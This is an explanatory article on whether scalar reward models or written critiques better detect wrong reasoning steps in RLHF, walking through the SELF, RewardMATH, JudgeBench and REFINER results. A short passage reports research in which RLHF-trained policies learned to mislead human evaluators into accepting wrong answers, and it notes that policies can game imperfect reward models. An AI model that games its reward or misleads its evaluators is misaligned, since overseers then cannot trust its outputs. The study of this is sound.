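# Scalar reward models versus natural-language critiques: which one catches flawed reasoning steps

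## How a reward model scores an answer, and what a critique says instead

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers still use it, along with newer techniques, to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. RLHF relies on a second model, the reward model, which takes in a question and an answer and returns one number for the quality of the whole answer. A critique instead explains in a few sentences what is wrong with the answer, where, and sometimes how to fix it. *SELF* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on wrong answers to school mathematics problems and reported that the reward model recognised 24% of them and written feedback 72%.

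### The three steps of RLHF

Most later work follows a method from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers that contractors had written, and then began RLHF itself.

The first step is to collect preferences. Contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts the number of answers per prompt at four to nine. Each ranking breaks up into preference pairs, so nine ranked answers give 36 pairs. A pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label that marks the better one but doesn't include the reason for the choice.

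Next, the developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer in a pair the contractors preferred.

Finally they train the policy, which is the usual name for the language model in training. The policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

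E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the score. The second term is a penalty based on KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the policy's word probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, π_ref. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that copy. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy that drifts far enough can find answers that score well for bad reasons.

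In this last step, the reward model scores answers in place of the contractors, so training does not push the policy to avoid mistakes that leave the score unchanged. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Deciphered* that the whole procedure assumes that a numerical score can express what the user wants and that a machine-learning model can approximate that score. The dispute over critiques is largely about whether those assumptions hold for reasoning.

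### Where the number comes from

The rest of this explanation uses an example from the appendix of the *SELF* paper. Greg's alarm goes off three times in a day. The first time, it rings four times. The second time, it rings for three times as long as the first, and the third time for half as long as the second. How many times does it ring in all? It rings 3 × 4 = 12 times the second time and 12 / 2 = 6 times the third, so the total is 22. A language model's answer restated the problem correctly in one sentence but then gave the total as 4 + 3×3 + 2×2 = 24. The appendix also has a refined answer, which ends in 4 + 12 + 6 = 22.

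The two answers form a preference pair, with the refined one labeled "chosen" and the original "rejected". Lu and colleagues built their reward model's training data this way, presuming that a refined answer is better than the original.

Suppose a reward model gives the refined answer 1.2 and the original 0.4 (the scores are invented). The standard way to turn two scores into a prediction is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It puts the probability that a judge prefers the first answer at σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap here is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69. The training loss for the pair is

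loss = −log σ( r_chosen − r_rejected )

which comes to −log 0.69, or about 0.37. Had the model scored the answers the other way round, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs by pushing chosen answers up and rejected ones down. The push weakens as the gap grows: its strength is one minus the predicted probability, so 0.31 for a gap of 0.8 and about 0.05 for a gap of 3.

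The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give exactly the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. The scale therefore has no built-in zero and no point below which an answer counts as wrong. The alarm-clock answer's score of 0.4 means almost nothing unless it is compared with the 1.2.

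The loss also has no term for the reason behind a preference. Scoring answers on any property of the text that helps separate chosen from rejected ones will lower the loss, whether or not that property is correct arithmetic.

An ordinary language model ends in a layer that assigns a probability to every possible next word. A reward model usually has a small linear layer instead, which takes the model's internal state at the last token of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) and returns a single number. It produces no text before giving the score. *RLBFF* (2025), which trains both scalar judges and judges that write, reports that a scalar score takes as much compute as generating one token. The model therefore has to detect that 3×3 should have been 3×4 during that single pass over the text.

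### Other judges, same answer

The model described so far learns from preferences. When problems have a known solution, developers can instead use correctness as the label and train an outcome reward model to predict whether an answer is correct. This training needs no pairs. The model outputs a probability, so it has a natural cutoff at one half, which the Bradley–Terry score lacks. Many versions make a prediction at every token, and the developer averages or otherwise combines these into one score for the answer. During training, however, every token in an answer gets the same label. In the alarm-clock answer, every token is labeled "incorrect", including those in the opening sentence, which has nothing wrong with it. Lambert remarks that this kind of training does not capture errors of reasoning as such.

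A process reward model scores each step of an answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes outcome supervision, which gives feedback on the final result, from process supervision, which gives feedback on every intermediate step. The alarm-clock answer has two sentences, so a process reward model might return 0.96 for the restatement and 0.07 for the sum (these figures are also invented). A simple rule can then locate the error from the scores. For instance, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error and counts the solution as correct if no step scores that low.

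The step scores place the fault in the second sentence, which is more informative than the 0.4. But that sentence contains a wrong 3×3, a wrong 2×2 and a wrong total, and the single score of 0.07 covers all three. How much a step score conveys depends on how finely the text is divided. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *ProcessBench*, a test of error-finding in mathematics. Some of their solutions came in short fragments and others in long paragraphs with several inferences in each, so they had a language model redo the line breaks before any human looked for errors.

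A critic is a model that writes critiques. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the critic for the corpus that contains the alarm-clock problem. Their prompt asks for a step-by-step analysis, a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", and a refined answer if needed. In its critique of the answer about Greg's alarm, GPT-4 works through the three bouts, gets 4, 12 and 6, marks the final calculation as incorrect, gives the right total of 22 and ends with the verdict "incorrect". A reader could correct the answer from this text alone, but not from the score of 0.4 or the pair 0.96 and 0.07, because neither contains the 12 or the 6.

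The critique is also incomplete. The answer sets up the wrong expression, 4 + 3×3 + 2×2, and then evaluates it as 24 instead of 17. The critique rejects the whole equation and supplies a better one, but it doesn't mention the arithmetic error. It also opens by saying that the response "correctly interprets the problem", which is true of the restatement but hard to square with 3×3. *ScalePRM* (2025) lists this kind of failure, a correct label with a wrong or incomplete explanation, alongside missed errors, false alarms on sound steps, and final verdicts that contradict the analysis before them. An evaluation based only on the critique's last word would count this one as a full success.

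Generative reward models also produce text, but they use it to reach a verdict. The one in *RLBFF* first reasons about an answer in text and then replies Yes or No to a question about the answer's quality. The reward is the log-probability of Yes minus the log-probability of No. If the model puts 20% on Yes and 80% on No, the reward is about −1.4. The policy receives this number, as it would from a scalar reward model. Generating the text makes the model roughly a hundred times slower than a scalar one.

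Terminology varies, and the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) groups critics with generative reward models. It also describes "semi-scalar" models, which return both a score and a critique. Comparing scores with critiques requires distinguishing whether the judge writes before it decides from whether the policy learns from what the judge wrote. A generative reward model can benefit from written reasoning that the policy never receives.

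Answer checking uses no learned judge. A program compares the final answer with a known correct one and gives no reward if they differ, as when the answer is 24 and the correct one is 22. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and treats it as the newest of the main stages in training a modern assistant. A correct check establishes whether the final answer is right, but it needs a reference answer and doesn't evaluate the steps before the final answer.

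### What counts as a flawed step

Annotators need a definition of a wrong step, and Zheng and colleagues gave theirs four overlapping kinds of error. Mathematical errors are faults of calculation, algebra or formula, such as turning 17 into 24. Logical errors are invalid deductions and unwarranted assumptions. Conceptual errors come from misunderstanding or misapplying an idea in the problem. Writing 3×3 for "three times as long" as a bout of four is probably a conceptual error, though one could argue that it is a logical one. Completeness errors are missing conditions, constraints or justifications whose absence affects the validity of the solution.

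*LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier with labels that mark the first step lacking a justification, whether or not the gap causes problems later. Under these labels, a true but unsupported claim is an error, while the *ProcessBench* annotators would accept it. During training, the number of solutions in which the verifier flagged an earlier step than the annotators did rose from 158 to 379. *LeanPRM* attributes most of the verifier's shortfall on *ProcessBench* to this difference in convention, but notes that it has not tested this directly.

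In a long solution, a model may make an error and later correct it. Under the instructions in *OPV* (2025), a step counts as correct if a later revision properly repairs it.

After the first error, it becomes unclear which steps should count as correct. Suppose the alarm-clock answer had gone on from 3×3 = 9 to halve the 9 and get 4.5 for the third bout. The step would be wrong in its result even though the halving was valid. Zheng and colleagues make the same point with a solution that finds x = 2 where x should be 3 and then proceeds by valid algebra, which is why they ask only for the earliest error. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, similarly had annotators mark the first "major mistake", meaning a step that contains false information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Every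 step from there on was labelled "incorrect". *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that the literature had no formal definition of a correct step, and that under some labelling schemes a step can still count as correct after an earlier one has failed.

Even the first error is hard to locate in practice. *ProcessBench* required three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to agree, adding up to two more if the first three disagreed. It excluded the roughly 30% of solutions on which annotators never reached agreement. Among the remaining solutions to the easiest problem set, the first three annotators agreed on 96% of the sound ones and 67% of the flawed ones. On the hardest set, they agreed on 80% and 48%. Any measured accuracy at locating errors is therefore somewhat uncertain too.

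A solution can also contain a flawed step and still reach the right answer. Suppose a model had written 4 + 3×3 + 3×3 = 22. The arithmetic is valid and the total is right, but neither 3×3 has any basis in the problem. Answer checking would give this solution full reward. Uesato and colleagues therefore report two quantities: the final-answer error rate, which is the share of problems with a wrong result, and the trace error rate, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. They consider trace errors more worrying for safety, because a simple check catches a wrong result but misses faulty reasoning that leads to the right one. The formal definition in the *Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* paper excludes such cases by assuming that any solution with an incorrect step ends in an incorrect answer. However, Zheng and colleagues found flawed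 steps in very few of the correctly answered solutions to school problems, but in about half of those on their hardest olympiad-level set.

### Measuring a judge

The experiments repeatedly measure a judge's detection rate, which is the share of wrong answers it marks as wrong, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers it marks as wrong. If a judge flags 70 of 100 wrong answers and 20 of 100 correct ones, its detection rate is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. Neither rate is very informative without the other, because a judge that called every answer wrong would have a detection rate of 100%, and one that flagged 70% of answers at random would have a detection rate of about 70%.

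*ProcessBench* guards against this by scoring judges with F1, the harmonic mean of their accuracy on flawed solutions and their accuracy on sound ones. F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so accuracies of 90% and 30% give an F1 of 45%, although their average is 60%. Accuracy on flawed solutions is stricter than a detection rate because the judge has to identify which step is wrong. A judge that blamed the opening sentence of the alarm-clock answer would get no credit, even though it correctly judged the answer to be flawed.

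Pairwise accuracy is how often a judge ranks the better of two answers higher, and guessing gives 50%. It suits Bradley–Terry reward models because they are trained to make the same kind of comparison. But it does not convert into a detection rate. Preference pairs compare answers to the same prompt, so nothing in the loss ties the scores for one problem to the scores for another. Suppose a reward model gives 5 to the right answer and 3 to the wrong one on an easy problem, and 1 and −1 on a hard problem. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%, but any cutoff high enough to flag the wrong answer to the easy problem will also flag the right answer to the hard one.

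## How often reward models flag wrong answers

The comparison of 24% with 72% comes from a side experiment. Lu and colleagues wanted to show that a language model can improve by critiquing and correcting its own answers, and they trained another copy with RLHF as a baseline. The experiment dates from 2023 and used a model far weaker than current ones, so its measurement of reward models is mainly of historical interest. It is also unclear what the 24% measures. Scalar scores do better in later tests, which use better reward models and clearer definitions.

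### The SELF experiment

The base model was Vicuna-7B, a seven-billion-parameter chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA. It answered 3,500 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and 2,000 from the training sets that accompany SVAMP, a test of elementary word problems. GPT-4 then critiqued and refined each answer, as with the alarm-clock problem. It was told to repeat the original answer unchanged if it judged it correct.

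The baseline used this corpus without the critiques. Fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on the problems and refined answers raised its accuracy on the GSM8K test from 16.43% to 24.49%, and this fine-tuned model was the starting policy for RLHF. The reward model also started from Vicuna-7B and was trained on the pairs of original and refined answers.

For SELF, Lu and colleagues trained Vicuna on the whole corpus to write GPT-4's critique of an answer, to write the refined answer given that critique, and to write the refined answer directly from the problem. One model was therefore both policy and critic. It then answered about 4,000 more GSM8K problems and 1,000 from SVAMP's training sets, critiqued and refined its answers, discarded the refined answers that its critiques labelled incorrect, and was trained on the rest. Lu and colleagues ran three such rounds but compared only the first with RLHF, to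 keep the amounts of training data equal.

| Training | Accuracy on the GSM8K test |
|---|---|
| Refined answers only (starting policy for RLHF) | 24.49% |
| Refined answers, then RLHF | 25.55% |
| Critiques and refined answers | 25.39% |
| Critiques and refined answers, then one round on its own refined answers, unfiltered | 26.90% |
| The same round, filtered by its own critiques | 27.67% |

Lu and colleagues compared the two judges on the starting policy's wrong answers to the test problems. They report that the reward model identified 24% of these answers as incorrect and SELF's feedback identified 72%. The policy got 996 of the 1,319 problems wrong, so the sampling error on either percentage is about one and a half points, and chance cannot explain the gap.

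### What the 24% could mean

The reward model's scores have no built-in cutoff, so "identifying" a wrong answer needs a definition. Lu and colleagues explain that the reward model succeeds when it gives incorrect answers lower scores than correct ones. Random scoring would succeed half the time. On this reading, the reward model scored the wrong answer above the right one in about three cases out of four, which is much worse than chance. The critic had a different task, judging a single answer with no correct answer to compare. Lu and colleagues do not specify where the correct answers came from. They could have been other attempts by the policy, GPT-4's refinements or the solutions supplied with GSM8K.

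The table's caption defines the measure differently, as how accurately the feedback identifies correct and incorrect answers. This sounds like ordinary accuracy over all 1,319 answers. Since 24.49% of the answers were right, approving every answer would score 24.49% and rejecting every answer would score 75.51%. The reward model's reported 24% is almost exactly the score for approving everything, and the critic's 72% is slightly below the score for rejecting everything. The match may be a coincidence, but it would also occur if nearly all of the reward model's scores fell above an arbitrary cutoff.

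If the ranking definition is right, the reward model must have learned something that pointed away from correctness, which may have been a preference for GPT-4's style. Wherever GPT-4 repeated a correct answer unchanged, the two texts in the training pair were identical and would get equal scores whatever the model's weights, so the pair taught it nothing. Each remaining pair compared a Vicuna answer with GPT-4's rewrite. The rewrite was presumably right more often, but it also had GPT-4's wording and layout, and the reward model could reduce its loss just as well by learning to recognise those. The starting policy had also trained on GPT-4's rewrites, so its wrong answers probably resembled them. A reward model that favoured the style would score such answers highly, and might well place them above correct solutions written by humans. Lu and colleagues did not test this conjecture.

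The two models were also trained on different amounts of information. The critic was trained on thousands of GPT-4 explanations, each with a verdict and usually the location of the error. The reward model was trained only on labels showing which of two texts was supposed to be better. GPT-4's verdicts would have been enough to train an outcome reward model, but the experiment didn't include one, so it cannot separate the benefit of writing a critique from the benefit of more detailed training data.

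In a test in the paper's appendix, the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo replaced GPT-4 as the teacher that wrote the critiques and refinements. Accuracy after the first round of SELF fell from 27.67% to 25.11%, below the 25.55% from RLHF, whose pairs came from GPT-4. Changing the teacher made a bigger difference (2.56 points) than changing from RLHF to SELF with GPT-4 (2.12 points).

### The missing false-alarm rate

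The critic's 72% detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a critic that wrote "incorrect" every time would detect every wrong answer. Lu and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, but it can be estimated from the figures in their analysis of the filtering step.

In the filtering step, the model critiqued its own refined answers and kept those it judged "correct". This cut the GSM8K portion from about 4,000 answers to 1,800 and raised the share of right answers from 29.89% to 44.10%. The filter therefore removed about 1,800 of the 2,800 wrong answers, along with about 400 of the 1,200 right ones.

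| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,196 | 2,804 | 4,000 |
| Kept | 794 | 1,006 | 1,800 |
| Rejected | 402 | 1,798 | 2,200 |
| Share rejected | 34% | 64% | 55% |

The critic rejected about 64% of the wrong answers and about 34% of the correct ones. The paper rounds its totals to the nearest hundred or so, which could move either rate by about two points. A filter that discarded 55% of the answers at random would have rejected 55% of each kind, so the critic could tell right from wrong to some degree. Still, more than half of the answers it approved were wrong.

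These rates cannot be applied directly to the comparison with the reward model, because they describe refined answers to training problems, while the 72% describes a different policy's first attempts at test problems. Refined answers may be harder to judge because their remaining errors are ones the critic missed in the first version, or ones the model failed to fix or introduced while revising.

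The estimate helps with the conflicting definitions. If the critic detected 72% of the wrong answers on the test and had the same 34% false-alarm rate there, it would have correctly judged about 71% of all answers. The critic's figure is thus nearly the same whichever definition Lu and colleagues used. The reward model's figure could result from scoring wrong answers above correct ones or from approving every answer.

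### A small difference in accuracy

The policies differed much less than the judges. SELF reached 27.67% and RLHF 25.55%, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or 28 problems out of 1,319. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, and two equally good models would differ by 2.1 points or more about one time in five. Because both policies were tested on the same problems, a problem-by-problem comparison could be more sensitive, but it would require the individual results. Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs, and the paper reports only one figure for each method.

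Much of SELF's gain also came from steps other than filtering by critiques. Training on critiques and refinements together added 0.9 points over the starting policy for RLHF. A round of training on the model's own refined answers added another 1.5, and filtering those answers added the last 0.8. Lu and colleagues attribute the modest effect of filtering to the loss of more than half the data. Critiques also contributed to the earlier steps by guiding the refinements. But the difference between detecting 24% and 72% of errors cannot by itself explain the final accuracies, because SELF and RLHF also train the policy differently.

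### One right solution among ten

By 2024 researchers had standard tests for reward models. The first, the widely used RewardBench, has a mathematics subset that pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one for each problem. Several general-purpose reward models ranked the correct solution higher more than 95% of the time, which seemed to contradict the poor result in SELF.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* that these scores were misleading. Humans wrote the correct solutions in the subset, and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones. The human solutions are shorter, so a reward model that simply gives higher scores to solutions with fewer steps will do well. The subset also has only one pair of solutions per problem, and a reward model can rank the pair correctly for reasons that would fail with a different wrong solution.

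The replacement test, RewardMATH, has one correct solution and nine incorrect ones for each problem. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which reuses the test, reports that it has 483 problems. Each correct solution is a human one rewritten by GPT-4, which removes most of the difference in style between it and the incorrect solutions, which come from a range of language models. A reward model succeeds on a problem only if it scores the correct solution highest of the ten, which random guessing would do 10% of the time.

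*AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which describes an NVIDIA project to build mathematical language models and reward models, reports the results of both tests side by side. Some of them follow.

| Judge | RewardBench mathematics | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge | 70.7% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 72.5% | 26.0% |
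| ArmoRM-8B | 98.7% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 96.9% | 22.2% |
| InternLM2-7B reward model | 94.9% | 37.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 92.6% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 68.9% |

Most of the reward models available when RewardMATH appeared scored around 30% or lower. The benchmark requires choosing one solution out of ten, which is much harder than choosing one out of two. If the scores of right and wrong solutions follow normal distributions of equal width, 30% among ten corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 73%, and 69% among ten to about 93%. Real scores may not follow this pattern, so the conversion is rough. It suggests that typical reward models of 2024 could recognise correct mathematics to a limited extent and that style had inflated their near-perfect results on RewardBench.

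*Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer list, in which scalar models of whole answers score from 5% to 37%. Scoring each step separately did not help at that time. The four process reward models on the list, which work this way, scored between 14% and 20%. Du and colleagues also tried a method with no reward training. They measured the probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, gave to a solution's final answer after reading the steps before it. This method scored 27%, higher than most of the trained reward models.

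Four models on the list did worse than guessing. One of them, which Du and colleagues trained themselves from a 7B language model, resembles the reward model in SELF in size and origin. They sampled solutions from the same language model, labelled them by whether the final answer was right, and paired right solutions with wrong ones. The reward model scored 6.8% on RewardMATH, more than two standard errors below the 10% for guessing. Even training on genuine correctness labels can therefore produce a ranking that is worse than chance on other models' solutions. This makes the ranking interpretation of SELF's 24% somewhat more plausible than it first looks.

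The much higher results of the AceMath models show that the scalar format was not the main obstacle. These models use the usual linear layer to produce one score per solution. They were trained on many language models' solutions to 356,000 problems, each labelled right or wrong by its final answer. The smaller model has about as many parameters as Vicuna-7B, though it started from a language model with far more mathematical ability. It picked the right solution out of ten on 58% of the test problems. The best models still failed on almost a third.

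On RewardMATH, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as judges, scored below several scalar models, so producing text does not seem to be enough to make a judge better. The form of their verdicts may be part of the reason. When Du and colleagues had their 7B language model grade solutions in whole numbers, it tended to give high grades, could not separate solutions with the same grade, and scored 13%. Neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained as a critic, and both are now old.

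The project page of *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that scores on RewardMATH correlate strongly with the performance of policies optimised against the same reward models. If so, the difference between 20% and 69% matters for training as well as ranking.

### Scalar models on correctness tests in 2026

Two later tests cover more than mathematics. JudgeBench presents a right and a wrong answer to a difficult question about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or programming. PPE Correctness takes its questions from five existing tests with checkable answers, which cover graduate-level science, general knowledge, mathematics, programming and following precise instructions. The results below for both tests mean roughly the same thing as pairwise accuracy.

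*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve scalar models on the two tests. Eleven of them, including one with 70 billion parameters, score between 56% and 64% on PPE Correctness and between 53% and 66% on JudgeBench. The twelfth, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters, scores 75.1% and 73.4%.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest results for scalar models. It uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and attributes the improvement to larger and better-curated preference data.

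| Judge | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven earlier scalar models | 56–64% | 53–66% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3-8B | 75.1% | 73.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama-3.1-8B | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| The same, experimental version with more data | 87.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 67.1% | 59.8% |
| o3-mini as a judge, at high effort | – | 86.2% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, was the best judge in the Skywork comparison, but its lead over the scalar models varied by subject. On programming it judged every pair correctly, compared with 79% for the standard Llama-based scalar model, and on reasoning problems it scored 90% to the scalar model's 76%. The scalar model did better on knowledge questions, with 77% to o3-mini's 68%. On mathematics the scalar model scored 89.3% and o3-mini 87.5%, a difference of one pair out of the 56 in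 JudgeBench's mathematics part, so an evaluation of mathematics alone would have missed most of the advantage of reasoning.

These are the developers' own figures, and another test of the standard Llama-based model gave a weaker result. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests how well models rank several answers to a prompt by how closely they follow its instructions. The Skywork model's ranking had a correlation of 0.133 with the true one, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Ignoring ties, it ordered about 57% of pairs correctly. Following instructions is a different skill from checking a calculation, but the result shows that a model's average score on correctness tests guarantees little about its performance on other tasks.

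Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison between judging immediately and writing first in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*. They trained one Qwen3-8B model to compare two answers in either a fast mode, where its first token names the better answer, or a slow mode, where it reasons in text before naming one. On JudgeBench, the model scored 65.1% in the fast mode and 72.4% in the slow one. A 4B version showed a smaller gap, scoring 67.0% and 69.4%. The fast mode is not quite a standard scalar reward model, because it sees both answers at once, but it has to decide just as quickly.

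The Skywork model built on the same Qwen3-8B scored 73.4% on JudgeBench without writing a critique, but it was trained on far more data than the 20,000 examples Wu and colleagues used. Writing critiques thus improved a judge with little training by about seven points, and a scalar model with much more training reached the same level.

### From ranking to flagging

Pairwise tests don't measure how well a model judges a single answer, as the critic in SELF did. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) also tested the Llama-based Skywork model on this task in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They work for FuturixAI, which builds a competing judge, so they had some interest in a low score. They took one answer to each of 5,120 questions from PPE, so each right answer was compared with wrong answers to other questions. The right answer scored higher 70.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for their own judge.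 Their judge also produces no text, but it has about 26 billion parameters, and they adapted it to answer questions such as whether a response is correct.

The Skywork model's raw scores were no use for judging whether an answer was right. Agnihotri and Kapoor converted each score into a probability of being correct, using the function σ from the Bradley–Terry model. These probabilities averaged 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were right. With an average that high, at most a fifth of the answers can fall below 0.5, so a cutoff at 0.5 would catch at most about 38% of the wrong answers, even if every answer it flagged were wrong. Tested this way, one of the best scalar models available would seem almost as bad at detecting wrong answers as the reward model in SELF.

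Agnihotri and Kapoor partly fixed this problem by using 100 answers marked as right or wrong to fit a new scale to the scores. They measured the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The gap was 0.217 for the Skywork model. Predicting 47% for every answer would give about 0.249, so the recalibrated scores contained only a little information about correctness.

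Rescaling the scores does not change how the answers rank. If the scores again follow normal distributions of equal width, a model that ranks right answers above wrong ones 70.8% of the time can detect about 64% of wrong answers while wrongly flagging 34% of right ones. These rates match those derived above for the SELF critic, but the critic evaluated a weak model's answers to school problems, while the Skywork model evaluated answers to questions that included graduate-level science.

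## Why one score can miss a wrong step: the case for critiques

Better training data has made scalar reward models much more accurate, but advocates of critiques think a single score will always discard information a policy could learn from. Between them, they identify five places where information about a wrong step can be lost. The annotator who compares two answers may not check the steps. The label omits the reason for the choice. The reward model has to judge an answer without writing out any reasoning, and it can predict many labels from style alone. Finally, training applies one score to every token in the answer.

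Lu and colleagues designed SELF around this view. They object that a scalar reward does not identify the error or how to fix it, and that developers must retrain the reward model for each quality they want to judge, whereas one critique can cover several. Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) built *REFINER*, an early system that trains a model on structured critiques. They argue that nobody has a clear way to define a single value that captures the different kinds of reasoning error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who developed *Text2Grad* to turn critiques into weight updates, add that a scalar hides where the error is.

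In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) order training methods by how much they compress verbal feedback. The methods that compress it least train a model on the full text of critiques. Others use feedback only to decide which answers to keep as training data, or reduce it to a score for each step. Preference training compresses feedback the most, because it reduces a comparison of two answers to one scalar. Tayal and colleagues accept that this loss of detail is increasingly worthwhile, because language models can now produce preference labels in large quantities.

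### Annotators who don't check the steps

Anyone who works through the alarm-clock problem will see that 3×3 should be 3×4, but a person comparing two long solutions may choose the one that sounds right. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "confidence bias" and lists it among the common faults of preference data. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes that readers may believe a statement because it is assertive, or take complex language as a sign that the writer is knowledgeable. It raises this concern about annotators who mark specific errors as well as those who state a preference, so written feedback from people could suffer from the same bias.

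*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that human approval does not always track correctness. When the researchers trained a policy on a perfect reward for correctness, it gave more correct answers, but human evaluators approved of its answers only slightly more often, or less often. On the question-answering task, the policy learned to give the right answer without improving its explanation, and its unconvincing explanations led evaluators to choose "unsure". Training on an imperfect reward raised approval much more, and also the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers.

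The problem is worse in mathematics because many annotators can't check the work. While building the Skywork-Reward-V2 data, Liu and colleagues found language models more efficient and reliable than human annotators on mathematics and code. They compared three ways of curating data, and human curation without language-model tools did worst.

Careful checking is possible with a different procedure. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) used annotators with no expertise in the tasks to mark each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. They could submit only after marking every step or finding one error, and at least three people annotated each solution. Harder material also needs experts. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step checking on difficult open-ended mathematics, most annotators had advanced degrees in the subject and all had official solutions. Three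 rounds of review followed the first annotation, and the whole process took more than 500 hours.

### What the label leaves out

Suppose a second model answers the alarm-clock problem with 4 + 12 + 6 = 24. Its expression is right but its addition is wrong, whereas the original answer set up the wrong expression. An annotator who compares each answer with the correct one, 22, labels both "rejected". These labels don't show that the first model needs training on interpreting "three times as long" and the second needs training on addition.

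Information theory gives a rough measure of the information a single score loses. A pass-or-fail label carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which it reaches only if both values are equally likely. If 90% of answers pass, the average is 0.47 bits. A preference label has the same 1-bit limit. If an annotator instead names the first wrong step in a ten-step solution, or reports that there is none, the label has eleven possible values and carries up to log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits.

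That maximum requires all eleven outcomes to be equally likely, which means only one solution in eleven is right. If half the solutions are right and the first errors are spread evenly over the ten steps, the average is 1 + ½ log₂ 10 = 2.66 bits. Naming the step then conveys between two and three times as much information as a verdict, and a correction would add more. On the same measure, the preference labels for all 5,500 problems in SELF's corpus amount to less than 700 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph. However, bits measure how much feedback could convey, not whether it is useful, so a long critique of an answer's layout carries many bits without helping to locate the error.

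Answers with entirely different errors can receive the same score. *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training method that uses critiques of each step, argues that this happens because a chain of reasoning has many dimensions and a score has one. The difference in dimension is not enough to establish this, since a single real number with enough digits could encode any finite text. Reward models do not use their scores this way because the loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so nothing in training makes the digits describe an error.

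Some developers of scalar models also criticize the labels. Liu and colleagues call it a fundamental flaw that current preference data includes both answers but ignores the actual difference between them. Ordinary feedback often combines praise with criticism, and a single rating merges the two. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives the example "Good start, but the code can be more efficient".

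### REFINER, an early comparison

Paul and colleagues tried to supply, in a simple form, the reason that a score leaves out. Their policy turns a word problem into an equation, and a critic gives the type of error, from a fixed set, and usually its position, as in "the operator in #0 is incorrect". To train the critic, they damaged correct equations by removing, replacing or adding symbols, so they always knew what was wrong. The policy learned to produce the correct equation from the problem, its own faulty attempt and the feedback.

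They compared this with reinforcement learning on a scalar reward. The figures below are the percentage of SVAMP problems where the policy produced exactly the right equation.

| Training | Policy with 220 million parameters | Policy with 770 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 34.1 | 46.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on a scalar reward | 31.5 | 48.2 |
| REFINER | 47.2 | 53.8 |
| REFINER, no critic during the test | 39.8 | – |

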